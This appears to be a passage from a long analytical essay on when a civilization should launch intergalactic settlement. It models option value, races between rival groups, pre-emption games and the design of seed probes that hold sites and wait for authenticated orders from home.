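The example also assumes that both sets of values have the same amount at stake. If one set's ideal future were worth 1,000 and the other's 100, the civilization could launch under the first set and expect 505. A 60% chance of learning which set was right would raise that only to 532, so waiting would be better only if the risk was below about 5%. Learning that the second set was right would add little, because the civilization would already be acting on the values with more at stake. The calculation therefore depends on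 a prior choice about how to compare the two scales, since moral theories don't share a common unit.

### When to stop thinking

In practice, a civilization would learn gradually and could launch in any year. Let q(T) be the expected value of a launch after T years of thought, h the hazard rate and λ the yearly loss from receding galaxies. As before, h should include only the danger that a launch would remove. The best launch date is the T that maximizes

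q(T) × exp(−(h + λ)T).

One more year of thought raises the first factor by the proportion q′/q, where q′ is the yearly gain in q, and lowers the second by the proportion h + λ. The civilization should therefore launch when q′/q falls to h + λ. A forester follows the same rule when felling a tree once its yearly growth rate drops to the interest rate. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal, 1997) describes the choice as a trade-off between getting a larger benefit and getting it sooner.

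If the starting value is still 55 and the maximum 100, and each year of thought closes about a thousandth of the remaining gap, then the value of a launch after T years is q(T) = 100 − 45 × exp(−T/1000). The first year of thought adds about 0.08% to that value, so if the annual hazard is higher, the civilization should launch at once.

| Hazard rate per year | Best wait | Expected value with the best wait |
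|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | none | 55 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,600 years | 77 |
| 1 in a million | 6,100 years | 99.3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10,700 years | 99.99 |
| Zero | 14,700 years | almost 100 |

Making the civilization safer lengthens the best wait, but not by much. Even with no hazard, the best wait would be 14,700 years, because after that another year of thought would add less value than the tiny loss of galaxies would take away.

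That result depends heavily on how quickly learning slows. Suppose instead that thought closes half the gap in the first 1,000 years but takes 9,000 years to close nine tenths of it, so that q(T) = 100 − 45/(1 + T/1000). The best wait is then about 20,000 years at a hazard of one in a million, and about 1.6 million years with no hazard. MacAskill's two suggestions for the long reflection, 10,000 years and perhaps a million, could both be right under different assumptions about learning. Nobody has data showing which curve moral progress follows.

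Faster thinking shortens the wait, but by a smaller factor than the gain in speed. If AI made the civilization learn a hundred times as fast along the first curve, the best wait at a hazard of one in a million would fall from 6,100 years to about 107. The rule of launching as soon as q′/q falls to h + λ also depends on progress slowing steadily. If a century of little progress came before a great discovery, a civilization that followed the rule would launch too early.

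### What thinking about values can add

Most of the theory is about learning facts, such as next year's price. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar result for people who are unsure of their own values. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. At first they see a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. After some thought, they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about.

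The proof's two main assumptions are that a person's present rating of an option equals the average rating they expect to give it after further thought, and that they think different versions of the option might differ in value. Under these assumptions, thinking first has a positive expected value, because the person can pick the best version instead of accepting the average. If each round of thought loses a fixed amount of value and brings a smaller gain than the last, they should stop when the next gain would be smaller than the loss.

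London and Mohseni's bargaining result is relevant to a civilization whose members disagree, although they don't discuss space. They show that two parties who might value different parts of a prize can both expect to gain from working out what each wants before they divide it. In the launch example, waiting could therefore help even if nobody discovered which values were right. The two sides might find a plan worth 80 to each, and launching under it would be better than gambling on 100 or 10.

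### Whether anyone learns and acts on it

Keeping an option open adds no value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Fisher stresses this, and the OECD likewise lists the chance to gather information, uncertainty and irreversibility as conditions of option value. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, allows one other reason for delay: the action itself may become more beneficial later, for example because ships get faster.

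Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz apply option value to space in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They ask how valuable it is for humanity to survive so that later people can decide whether to settle space. Later people might have better values, understand better what settlement would be like, or be more willing to act on moral reasons. To reject settlement when it would be bad, they would have to do well enough on all three, resist strong economic incentives, and prevent any single group from settling anyway.

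The value of waiting falls quickly when it depends on several requirements that must all hold. If the launch example had three such requirements, each with an independent 50% chance of holding, the civilization would have only a 12.5% chance of learning the right values and acting on them. Waiting would then be worth about 61 instead of 82, and would be worthwhile only if the risk was below about 9%.

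Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future whose value probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and estimated the option value at 0.07. If the future's value followed a bell curve centred on zero with that probable range, the option would be worth about 0.22 to people who always recognized and stopped a bad future. On that assumption, their estimate implies that real people would achieve about a third of what perfect judgment and self-control would.

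They also argue, much as Gloor does, that the option fails when a civilization most needs it, because the rulers or machines in control of the worst futures would never consider stopping. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this objection. In the comments, one reader imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and first reflects at length on whether to make them green or blue.

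The objection was originally about whether uncertainty about the future is a strong reason to prevent extinction. It is weaker against postponing a launch, because a civilization that is already careful can still make a serious mistake, and waiting helps in those futures. Even so, the value of keeping the option open depends on how well the people who inherit it will choose. If they are likely to choose worse than people today, Brauner and Grosse-Holz would rather decide now. But every generation could say this about the next one, including generations with terrible values.

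### Values that get worse

In the economists' model, information can't do harm because the planner's aims stay the same. But a civilization that debates its aims for thousands of years may end up with worse ones. Suppose that during the wait it has a chance p of discovering the right values and a chance d of becoming convinced of the wrong ones. Ignoring the risk of losing everything in the meantime, waiting is then worth 55 + 45 × (p − d). If p and d are equal, waiting is worth no more than launching now, however much people's opinions have changed. If the risk of losing everything is 1%, p must exceed d by about 1.2 percentage points for waiting to be worthwhile.

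London and Mohseni's proof doesn't remove this problem, because it measures the gain from further thought by people's final ratings, which could be mistaken. It also covers only people working out what their existing commitments involve, not people whose commitments are replaced. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think values could drift very quickly if future people include digital minds, which would lack the common brain structure that keeps human cultures somewhat alike.

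They still expect later values to overlap somewhat with the values people today would reach on reflection. They therefore think p is larger than d, but they say the size of the overlap is hard to estimate. A civilization could try to increase the difference between p and d by recording the reasons for its original views and requiring later generations to answer them before launching.

### Whether waiting can be undone

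The canyon example works because leaving a canyon alone keeps both choices open. Waiting to launch, however, permanently loses some galaxies. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. MichaelA treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and on that measure the losses from waiting and from launching differ greatly. A 10,000-year wait loses about two millionths of the galaxies, while a launch under the wrong values loses 90% of the value in the example.

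*The nutshell kings* (2022), a defence of human space settlement, argues that the case for delay in space has the same structure as the case for delay in climate policy. The comparison is fair where waiting increases the danger of a catastrophe, but not for the loss of reachable galaxies. Greenhouse gases can do serious damage within decades, whereas the expansion of the universe would take about 50 million years to put 1% of what we can now reach beyond our reach.

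A pause may also be difficult to end, as Hanson fears. In the example, a pause that never ends is as bad as a catastrophe, because either way the civilization gets nothing from the galaxies. With a 20% chance of permanent stagnation and no other risk, waiting would still be worth about 66, more than launching now. Adding a 15% chance of catastrophe would reduce that to about 56, and the advantage would almost disappear. Rivals can also take away the option to wait. Pindyck gives the case of a firm that has to invest immediately because a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one.

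*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies' decisions about adopting AI, finds that greater uncertainty raises the value of waiting and can also raise the value of a small trial, but doesn't change the value of committing fully at once. MichaelA similarly suggests trying a less promising but more easily reversed version of a risky action. For a launch, the trial might be a single settlement at a nearby star, provided, as already mentioned, that it can't send out probes of its own.

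### Futures worse than an empty universe

The example so far assumes that a launch under the wrong values still produces something worth having. If such a launch were worth −100 instead of 10, launching now would be worth zero on average, the same as never launching. With a 60% chance of learning, waiting would be worth 60, because a civilization that learned nothing could stay at home. Waiting would then be better than launching now unless extinction were certain.

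The kind of catastrophe matters much more here. Extinction during the wait leaves an empty universe, worth zero, while a takeover by a group that launches under the wrong values is worth −100. If all the risk came from takeovers, waiting would be the better choice only if the risk was below 37.5%. People who fear terrible futures therefore have a strong reason to wait, but they also have to prevent takeovers during the wait, and reducing the danger from asteroids or disease wouldn't help with that.

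Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt that future values will be the exact opposite of good ones, because so many values are possible that mistaken ones are more likely to be unrelated. The typical mistake would then have a value near zero. But they warn that indifferent rulers could do immense harm as a side effect, for instance by creating vast numbers of conscious digital workers and ignoring how they feel. The example's figure of 10 is too high if such side effects are common.

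### When more galaxies add little

The example also assumes that value grows in proportion to resources, so splitting the galaxies between the two sets of values is worth 55, the same as betting everything on one of them. If each further galaxy adds less than the one before, splitting does better. If value grows with the square root of resources, for example, half the galaxies under the right values would be worth 71 and the other half would add 7, so a split launch would be worth 78 for certain. The civilization would then have less to gain from learning, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 33% to about 15%.

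Splitting doesn't work if one side sees the other's ideal as a disaster, as in the dispute between the total and critical-level views. If a wrong launch is worth −100, the split is worth zero even under the square-root rule.

Some aims gain nothing from expansion beyond a certain distance. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* considers a superintelligence that wants only some result in its home galaxy and settles other galaxies to help achieve it. Settlements too distant to send anything back would be worth nothing to it. At most about an eighth of the reachable volume would be useful, and that part would shrink at the same proportional rate as the rest. Such a civilization would care much more about dangers at home than about its launch date, unless launching made home safer.

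### Probabilities that nobody can measure

The 60% chance of learning is invented, and there is no record of past civilizations from which to estimate the real chance. London and Mohseni note that the usual proofs that information is valuable can fail for people who can give only a range of probabilities.

Ranges for the chance of learning and the risk are sometimes enough to decide whether to wait. In the original example, waiting is always better if the chance of learning is at least 20% and the risk is at most 10%. If the chance of learning is only 1%, waiting is better only if the risk is below about 0.8%. A civilization that could not rule out a chance that low, and knew only that the risk was between 0.1% and 10%, could not tell whether to wait.

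A very cautious civilization could choose by comparing the worst result of launching, which is a launch under the wrong values, with the worst result of waiting, which is extinction. If a launch under the wrong values is worth 10, it is better than extinction, so the civilization would launch. If it is worth −100, it is worse than extinction, so the civilization would wait, provided that nobody else could seize control and launch in the meantime.

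## Sandberg's model of a race to settle the universe

A unified civilization loses very little by waiting, but if a rival could launch first, it might lose most of the sites it hoped to settle after even a short delay. In *Space races*, Sandberg calculates how fast a civilization could spread if speed were all that mattered, and which of two competing groups would arrive first.

### Limits on speed

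Sandberg assumes that the civilization has reached the limits of technology, so it can convert matter into energy without loss and aim accurately at distant galaxies. He also assumes that nobody can profitably seize an occupied site.

A group with a fixed stock of matter must divide it between building probes and powering them. If it turns a fraction f into probes, each kilogram of probe gets the energy contained in (1 − f)/f kilograms of matter. The launch speed is then c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. Turning half the matter into probes allows a launch at 87% of light speed, and turning a tenth into probes allows 99.5%. To stop at the destination, even a probe with a perfect rocket that emits only light needs a launch mass of 3.7 kilograms per kilogram of payload at the lower speed and 19.9 at the higher.

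Heavier probes can survive dust collisions at higher speeds. Sandberg assumes that a probe can survive a collision only if the impact energy is less than the energy of the chemical bonds holding the probe together. Under that assumption, a one-kilogram diamond probe could survive hitting a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram at up to about 63% of light speed, and a 100-kilogram probe could do so at up to 99.9%. Interstellar gas would also heat a cube-shaped probe one metre across to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, although a thin rod could go faster before getting that hot.

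### Why the richer group wins

Suppose two groups with the same technology start from the same place at the same time, and each can see the other's plans. The group with more resources can send probes of the same mass to the same destinations and spend its surplus on speed, so it arrives first everywhere. The poorer group might give up most of its targets and put all its energy into reaching a few. The richer group would see this and could speed up its own probes to those targets, though it might have to give up some others at first.

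Secrecy weakens this result, because the richer group cannot respond to a move it doesn't see. Limits on speed weaken it too. Once both groups' probes travel as fast as dust and heat allow, extra energy no longer helps, and luck during the flight may decide the winner. Sandberg expects such groups to launch even probes that will probably fail, much as people buy lottery tickets.

Competition doesn't always favour an early start, because a late ship can overtake an early one while ships are still improving quickly. Sandberg thinks rational competitors might all wait until their technology matures. But the richest group then takes everything, which gives a poorer group that foresees this a reason to launch early and in secret. The weakest group that can build a probe may therefore be the most likely to launch first.

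### Settling nearby first

A group can sometimes reach a distant place sooner by stopping to gather resources on the way. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends its probes straight to a destination 200 light-years away. They travel at 83% of light speed and arrive after 240 years. The other group can reach only 55% of light speed, so a direct trip would take 361 years. If it first settles nearby systems and then uses their combined resources for one fast launch, it can arrive after 214 years.

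The method works because the volume that settlers can reach grows with the cube of time. At 55% of light speed, ten years of spreading covers nearly 700 cubic light-years, which on Sandberg's assumptions contains the resources of almost three solar systems. The gathering must last at least seven years to yield enough to win, and no more than 40, because even light takes 200 years to make the trip and the first group takes only 240.

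The example assumes that settlers can use new resources almost at once. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that building up the industry would take about 40 years, which would use up the whole margin in a 200-light-year race. Over two million light-years at the same speeds, the margin is about 400,000 years, so a 40-year delay hardly matters. The first group could also have settled nearby systems itself, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake.

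This makes a partial wait harder to arrange. A group that wanted to leave other galaxies alone for now might still settle the nearest stars, and its rivals could reasonably see that as preparation for a long-distance launch.

### How a rival changes the value of waiting

A rival makes waiting riskier. If the rival has a chance g each year of launching and taking a share s of the sites, each year of waiting reduces the expected value by a further fraction g × s. In the earlier example of gradual learning, the first year of thought raised the value of a launch by about 0.08%. A rival with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of launching and taking 90% of the sites would reduce the expected value by 0.09%, so the civilization should launch at once even if it faced no other danger.

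That calculation treats the rival's launch as a matter of chance, but the rival is also choosing when to launch. Economists call this a pre-emption game: each side moves earlier than it would alone because it fears that the other will move first. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analyse two firms choosing when to adopt an invention. If moving first is more profitable, a firm that expects its rival to move in a certain year will move slightly sooner. The rival can reason in the same way, so the date keeps getting earlier until moving first is no more profitable than moving second.

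In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, the economist Haddock shows how much this can cost, using an example adapted from Yoram Barzel. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West, they would earn an amount that rises by 10 each year and reaches 200 in some future year. The best time to move is that year, when the two returns are equal. But if the first occupant keeps the land for ever, someone will accept 190 the year before to secure the later gains, and someone else will accept 180 the year before that. At a discount rate of 10%, a farmer takes the plot ten years early, and the losses in those ten years cancel all the gains that follow.

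In this example, the occupant arrives 1/r years too soon, where r is the discount rate. That would be 100 years at a rate of 1% a year, and 1,000 years at 0.1%. Patient people will accept more years of loss for a permanent gain, so groups that care about the distant future could race hardest.

There is some evidence that people race in this way. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* examines more than 73,000 homestead claims and finds that settlers raced faster when the land was better or racing was cheaper. Racing therefore used up part of the land's value.

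### A race between two groups

Suppose two groups both face the choice in the earlier launch example, where launching now was worth 55 and launching after a period of thought was worth 82, leaving disasters aside. If they launch at the same time, they split the sites equally, but a group that launches alone takes 90%. Each group cares only about its own sites.

| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
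| **A waits** | A gets 41, B gets 41 | A gets 8.2, B gets 49.5 |
| **A launches now** | A gets 49.5, B gets 8.2 | A gets 27.5, B gets 27.5 |

A does better by launching now whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore launch and get 27.5, although each would have got 41 if both had waited. The value of further thought hasn't changed, but competition keeps both groups from waiting for it.

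The result depends on the share a group can take by launching alone. If that share is below about 75%, launching alone is worth less than 41, and two groups that trust each other can both wait. Below about 66%, waiting is better even if the rival has already launched. This fits Fudenberg and Tirole's finding that both firms can hold back if moving first gains them little. The temptation to launch is greatest once ships approach their final speed, because a late starter can no longer catch up.

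Groups also have much less reason to race if their values are similar than if they regard each other's settlements as worthless. If A and B each count the other's results as worth at least 26% of their own, launching alone is no longer better than waiting together.

### Competition that selects for speed

Hanson (1998) argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that competition could also change the settlers. He assumes that settlers' values vary, that each settlement makes its own decisions, and that an empty site belongs to whoever lands first. After enough generations, the settlers at the frontier will be those who acted in ways that kept them there.

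Suppose a settlement launches N probes and one in A survives the trip, so that each settlement founds N/A new ones on average. If N/A were above one at the frontier, some settlers could leave sooner or fly farther and still replace themselves, and they would pull ahead to become the new frontier. Hanson concludes that settlements at the leading edge must put all their growth into staying in front, which brings N/A down to one. A settlement there that launches a thousand probes will therefore lose 999 of them on average.

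Hanson finds that if probes face a constant risk per light-year, frontier settlers do best to stay at a site until its growth starts to slow, because leaving earlier would mean giving up too many future probes. By the same logic, even people who wanted to win the race would stay in the solar system until economic growth here began to slow.

Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fell behind would hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilizations. The resources they leave unused could therefore account for as much of the waste as the resources they burn.

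### How much a race could waste

Hanson's paper doesn't estimate the share of resources that would be lost, and the selection it describes needs many generations of independent settlements. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan has only two or three generations of probes, so little of that selection could occur.

Sandberg also doubts that settlers would use much of their resources to travel faster. Sending probes at 87% of light speed requires no more than the solar system can supply. To give each probe 100 million times as much kinetic energy, settlers would have to gather resources over a radius only 464 times as large, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Even this extreme case would use a tiny part of the reachable universe.

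Sending more probes could be more wasteful than sending faster ones. In the standard economic model of a lottery between two equal contestants, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on tickets, so half the value is lost. Groups racing from the solar system could not lose close to half the universe, because they have only one solar system's resources to use. But if settlers fought over each new galaxy using the resources of the last, they could repeat the loss at every step. The total waste may therefore depend mainly on the number of steps in the race.

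*Relativistic Colonization* makes a more pessimistic case. It describes probes that gather matter and copy themselves in flight, so that they reach all parts of a galaxy at about the same time. To bring matter up to their own speed, they would have to push other matter backwards, which would make that matter harder for later arrivals to use. The worry is that settlers would burn a large part of the reachable resources, perhaps most, as rocket fuel. One reader replied that picking up matter at such speeds takes a huge amount of energy, and that detours to collect it could take more time than the extra speed saved. The essay has no calculation that settles the point.

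Sandberg is more worried about conflict and hasty use of resources. If the disputed argument for saving computation until the universe has cooled is right, using resources too early could reduce the computation they allow by a factor of 10³⁰. Groups that feared losing their resources would have a reason to use them quickly, so a race could cause this kind of loss even if the flights themselves used few resources.

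### Alien rivals

Alien civilizations could also take galaxies during a delay. Sandberg calculates that if there are λ expanding civilizations per unit of volume, settlers should concentrate on distances of around λ^(−1/3). There are few galaxies to win at shorter distances, and aliens will probably have reached the more distant ones first. He describes λ as a rate per volume of space and time, but the formula works only if λ is a density in space. If one galaxy in a million produced such a civilization, the distance would be about a billion light-years, using Ord's figure for the average density of galaxies.

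In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate how common expanding alien civilizations are from the timing of life on Earth and the fact that we see no alien-controlled regions in the sky. They conclude that these civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. These figures depend on the theory that such aliens explain why humans appeared so early. If aliens are much rarer, the nearest may be too far away to compete for any galaxy we can reach.

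Even on these estimates, a delay of centuries matters very little. If both sides expand at nearly the speed of light, a thousand-year delay by one side moves the border between them about 500 light-years. A sphere containing 100,000 galaxies has a radius of about 300 million light-years, so the side that waits would lose about one part in 200,000 of that volume. For 30 million galaxies, the loss would be about one part in 1.3 million. Both losses are larger than the loss to the expansion of the universe over the same period, which is about one part in 5.5 million. A small gain in wisdom or safety would outweigh any of them. With a million-year delay, the side that waits could lose up to 0.5% of its volume.

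Rivals at home are a more urgent problem, because a lead of a few years could decide who gets almost everything. But they can negotiate and inspect each other's launchers. A proposal to aliens 500 million light-years away would take 500 million years to reach them, and settlers from both sides would probably meet before a reply arrived.

### Shares agreed before the race

If racing leaves everyone worse off, the groups have a reason to agree on shares beforehand. Haddock recommends this for land and minerals, citing the US government, which claimed the mineral rights on its continental shelf and auctioned them as they became usable. A buyer who owns a site gains nothing by occupying it early. Haddock would reserve a limited form of first possession for things nobody can define in advance, such as inventions. Astronomers can already map galaxies, so the groups could settle who owns them before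 anyone leaves.

In the two-group example, suppose each group owns half the sites no matter when it arrives. Launching now is then worth 27.5 to either group and waiting is worth 41, whatever the other does. If a group caught preparing a secret launch lost everything, inspectors would only have to catch about one in five such attempts to make cheating worth less, on average, than complying.

A group that expects to win the race has less reason to sign an agreement. On Sandberg's account, the richest group would take everything in an open race, so half may look like a poor offer to that group. It might still give the others something to keep them from launching early in secret. An agreement should be easier to reach before anyone knows who will be ahead.

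Some groups might refuse any share. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete (2025)* distinguishes races that every side would prefer to avoid from conflicts with "locusts", which value growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. A promise of galaxies to use later would not satisfy them, so the other groups would have to stop them from launching.

The agreement also has to hold after launch, when people at home can do little to enforce it. Sandberg warns that major waste could follow if settlers lose contact before they have good ground rules. Haddock adds that if one authority can claim everything and hand it out, others will compete to be that authority.

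## Probes that hold a site and wait for instructions

A group that fears losing the race Sandberg describes but doubts its own values could send seed probes, which take sites now and leave them undeveloped until the group knows what it wants and sends orders.

### Who proposed it

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, mentioned the possibility in 2012 while arguing that a civilization that cares about happy lives can expand almost as fast as "locusts" that care only about expanding. Its probes could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the last accessible galaxies, and only then start creating good lives. The extra instructions would add so little to a probe's mass that he estimated the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion, which would leave the civilization a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. He added that the instructions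 could spell out the final aims or tell the probes to obey further orders travelling behind the frontier.

Robin Hanson replied that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Shulman's probes would use resources at their sites to expand the frontier faster. The idea of thinking at home while the ships are away came from a reader of a 2021 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano had suggested that people let AI systems compete for resources on their behalf while the people separately work out what they want. The reader worried that competition would scatter ships to places that could never communicate again, and listed several remedies, including a pause and settlers who do their own moral thinking. Another was to send the ships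 ahead and have them obey only instructions signed with the right code, which their owners would transmit after they finished bargaining on Earth.

Christiano thought it fairly likely that ships would be slow enough for this to work, but he called the scheme "pretty unlikely" and gave no figure. He expected people to reach agreements before anyone left the solar system, because minds running on computers might think a million times as fast as humans. He also estimated that each year of delay would lose only about a billionth of the value. If everything else failed, though, he thought sending instructions later would be fairly painless. The reader objected that discussion among biological humans would be much slower. Christiano agreed, saying he had imagined it taking ten years or more, perhaps a generation, and now wondered whether even that was realistic.

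### From launch to development

A seed probe would have to go through these steps:

1. The builders launch it with rules for holding the site and a way to recognize genuine orders.
2. On arrival, it brakes and picks an asteroid or planet with useful material and a source of power.
3. It builds what it needs to last: collectors, a repair shop, spare copies of its memory and a large antenna.
4. It secures the site against other probes.
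5. It points the antenna towards home and listens.
6. When a message arrives, it checks that the message is genuine and complete, and compares it with any earlier ones.
7. If the message passes, it builds what the message describes.

A seed probe at one star holds only that star. *Relativistic Colonization* describes a scenario in which a probe reaches a galaxy the size of the Milky Way 20,000 years before a rival fleet. In that time the probe can send copies no further than 20,000 light-years, enough to cover at most 16% of a disc 100,000 light-years across. The rival fleet arrives everywhere at once and takes the rest. The essay's fleet multiplies in flight, which may not be practical, but a rival could get the same result by launching many probes at different parts of the galaxy. To hold the whole galaxy, the seed probe would have to put defended stations around most of the galaxy's stars,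 perhaps 100 billion of them, before it received any instructions.

Each station would also need a way to deter attack. If it threatened to ruin the resources it was preserving, as in Sandberg's model, it would need the means to do so.

Beren Millidge, who warns that he is not a physicist, has sketched the engineering of intergalactic probes, which would have to navigate and repair themselves in flight. If the builders aim at a galaxy ten billion light-years away, they see it as it was ten billion years ago, and a probe at 90% of light speed needs at least another 11 billion years to get there. They can aim only at a region where they expect matter to be, so the probe has to find the galaxy and correct its own course. It must also steer around gram-sized debris and use lasers to electrically charge smaller grains so that a magnetic field can push them aside. Few parts would last for billions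 of years, so the probe must manufacture replacements as it flies.

Millidge allows 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment for each tonne of payload, far more than Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator would need. He would still send 100 or 1,000 probes to each galaxy, because he expects most to fail. If several survived, they would arrive as separate armed machines and have to recognize one another as allies without help from home.

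Such a probe could observe, plan and manufacture without supervision long before it landed. Millidge assumes that by then its builders know how to make it follow their goals faithfully. Any settlement probe depends on that assumption, but a seed depends on it for longer, because it must be able to develop a galaxy yet hold off, possibly for millions of years.

### How much thinking time the journey allows

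A ship with speed v takes d/v to cover a distance d, while light takes d/c. Home can therefore keep thinking for

d/v − d/c

after the launch, and its orders will still arrive no later than the ship. This table gives that slack for four targets.

| Target | Ship at 50% of light speed | 80% | 99% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri (4.3 light-years) | 4.3 years | 1.1 years | 16 days | 4 hours |
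| A star 100 light-years away | 100 years | 25 years | 1 year | 4 days |
| A star 10,000 light-years away | 10,000 years | 2,500 years | 100 years | 1 year |
| Andromeda (2.5 million light-years) | 2.5 million years | 625,000 years | 25,000 years | 250 years |

If probes travel at 99% of light speed and people reflect for 10,000 years before sending instructions at light speed, the instructions would arrive before the probes at any target more than about a million light-years away. After a million years of reflection, they would still arrive first at targets more than about 99 million light-years away, which include nearly all the reachable galaxies. If people needed only a generation, as Christiano imagined, the instructions would arrive first at any star more than about 3,000 light-years away.

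Nearby stars allow almost no slack, and Christiano expected them to be the main prize in any early race, if whoever arrived first could keep them. But a probe can also wait after it arrives, and 10,000 idle years would waste only a millionth of the light a star like the Sun emits in its lifetime. The slack is how long people can deliberate without losing anything, and they could deliberate a good deal longer at little loss. The probe can wait only as long as it can keep rivals out and still obey its owners.

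For galaxies outside the Local Group, the expansion of space adds a deadline for sending orders. The same formula works on Ord's map if the ship maintains its speed and the answer is read as the distance light covers on the map before the orders leave. Ships at 99% of light speed can reach galaxies up to about 16.3 billion light-years away. Orders to a galaxy at that limit must leave home within about 165 million years, or they will never arrive. For a galaxy half as far away, the last message that can arrive leaves about 12 billion years from now. Coasting ships fall further behind light as space expands, which leaves more time to send orders. At the edge of the region that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes can reach, orders could leave more than two billion years after the launch and still arrive before the probe.

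The expansion of the universe also weakens the signal. A message sent today to a galaxy halfway to the edge of the reachable universe would take about 12 billion years to arrive. By then its waves would be twice as long, and an hour's transmission would take two hours to receive. Messages sent closer to the deadline would arrive later, fainter and more stretched out, without limit. The senders also would not know which star the probe had chosen, so they would have to cover the whole galaxy or wait for the probe to report. Reports from most of the settled volume could never reach home, so the senders would be giving orders to probes that might have failed long ago.

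### Which orders a probe should obey

With existing cryptography, a sender can sign orders with a secret key, and a probe can check them with a matching public key that cannot produce signatures. A rival who took the probe apart would learn nothing that helped to forge an order. But these signatures rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and someone might solve them during a million-year wait. The sender could instead share a different secret with each probe and use it to authenticate orders in a way that no amount of computing can defeat, but a rival who opened a probe could read its secret and forge orders to it. A cautious builder would design each probe to require both kinds of proof before it obeys an order.

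Thieves could still steal the keys. Home could split the authority among ten keyholders and have the probes obey any seven. If thieves had an independent 10% chance of getting each key, they would have about a one-in-110,000 chance of getting at least seven. But if each keyholder also had an independent 10% chance of losing their key, there would be a 1.3% chance of losing four or more, which would leave too few to ever give a valid order again. If the probes required only four keys, the "one-in-110,000" chance would apply to losing too many keys and the 1.3% chance to theft.

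Those figures mean little if one event can compromise everyone at once. Christiano saw this as the main obstacle to the scheme, since people's descendants abroad would be vulnerable whenever their descendants at home fell under someone else's control. A group that seized the solar system could capture all ten keyholders and force them to produce valid signatures. It would then control every waiting site without launching anything. But if the keyholders managed to destroy their keys in the first hours of the coup, the seeds would shut the new rulers out of every galaxy already taken.

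Genuine orders can also conflict, because the government that signs one may fall and its successor may sign another. If probes obey the first valid order, every faction with access to the keys has a reason to transmit before deliberation is finished, so the race to expand resumes among factions at home. If they obey the latest, any order can be overridden until construction makes it irreversible. One compromise is for each probe to wait a fixed time after receiving an order, say 1,000 years, and carry it out only if no cancellation follows. Owners who recovered from a short coup could withdraw the usurper's orders. But a usurper who held power for more than 1,000 years would still see those orders carried out, and anyone able to send cancellations could block development indefinitely.

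The reader who proposed the scheme to Christiano also pointed out that people bargaining on Earth may be unable to verify how someone else's ships will react to a given message. A builder could hide a second code that overrides the agreed one, and the other parties would find out only when the ships obeyed it, if ever. The reader thought the scheme might need a lot of coordination beforehand. The parties would probably have to inspect every probe or build them together. That is easier than agreeing on what to do with the galaxies, but it has to happen before the launch, when each side is in a hurry.

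### Decay, drift and changes of meaning

Copying errors are the easiest long-term problem to solve. Shulman notes that machines can compare spare copies of their data and use error-correcting codes, which makes a meaningful mutation many orders of magnitude less likely than in living things. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping between yearly checks, and the probe keeps 25 copies and uses the majority value for each bit. If the copies fail independently, the chance that any error survives a check in an exabyte of memory is about one in 24 trillion. Over a billion years of checks, the chance is about one in 24,000.

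Comparing copies doesn't reveal a mistake that every copy contained at launch. It also doesn't keep the antenna working, or stop a probe that can improve its own software from changing how it interprets its rules. A probe that never changed would be more predictable, but it might lose its site to rivals with another million years of technology. Its home civilization could send new designs to keep it competitive, but each update would be an instruction capable of rewriting the probe.

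Meaning is harder to preserve than data, because the probe has to understand orders from people who, after 10,000 years of thought, may use concepts that didn't exist when it left. The builders could restrict orders to a menu, such as "develop under plan 3" or "leave the galaxy alone". A forged order could then do only what the builders had considered acceptable, but people at home could never use an idea that nobody had thought of before the launch, and finding such ideas is much of the purpose of a long reflection. If the probe instead accepts any program it is sent, people at home can use everything they have learned, but anyone who can forge an order can also make the probe run any program they like.

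Forethought raises a similar problem for its probes that enforce a common code. Rules that are too hard to update could block moral progress, but rogue actors could alter rules that are too easy to update. Forethought also warns that one shared bug could make identical machines all fail. Seeds copied from a single design would have the same weakness.

### When no order comes

A probe that receives no instructions can't determine whether its owners are extinct, still deciding, or cut off by someone jamming the signal. Its builders therefore have to choose a default rule before launch, when they know least. The probe could leave the site empty forever, develop it according to the aims its builders held at launch, or give it to whoever arrives next.

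It matters what the probes do by default if no instructions arrive. If home survives and has no rivals, sending probes early gains almost nothing, because so few galaxies move out of reach during the wait. Probes are worth sending because of rivals and disasters, and if a disaster kills everyone at home, the default alone determines what the probes do.

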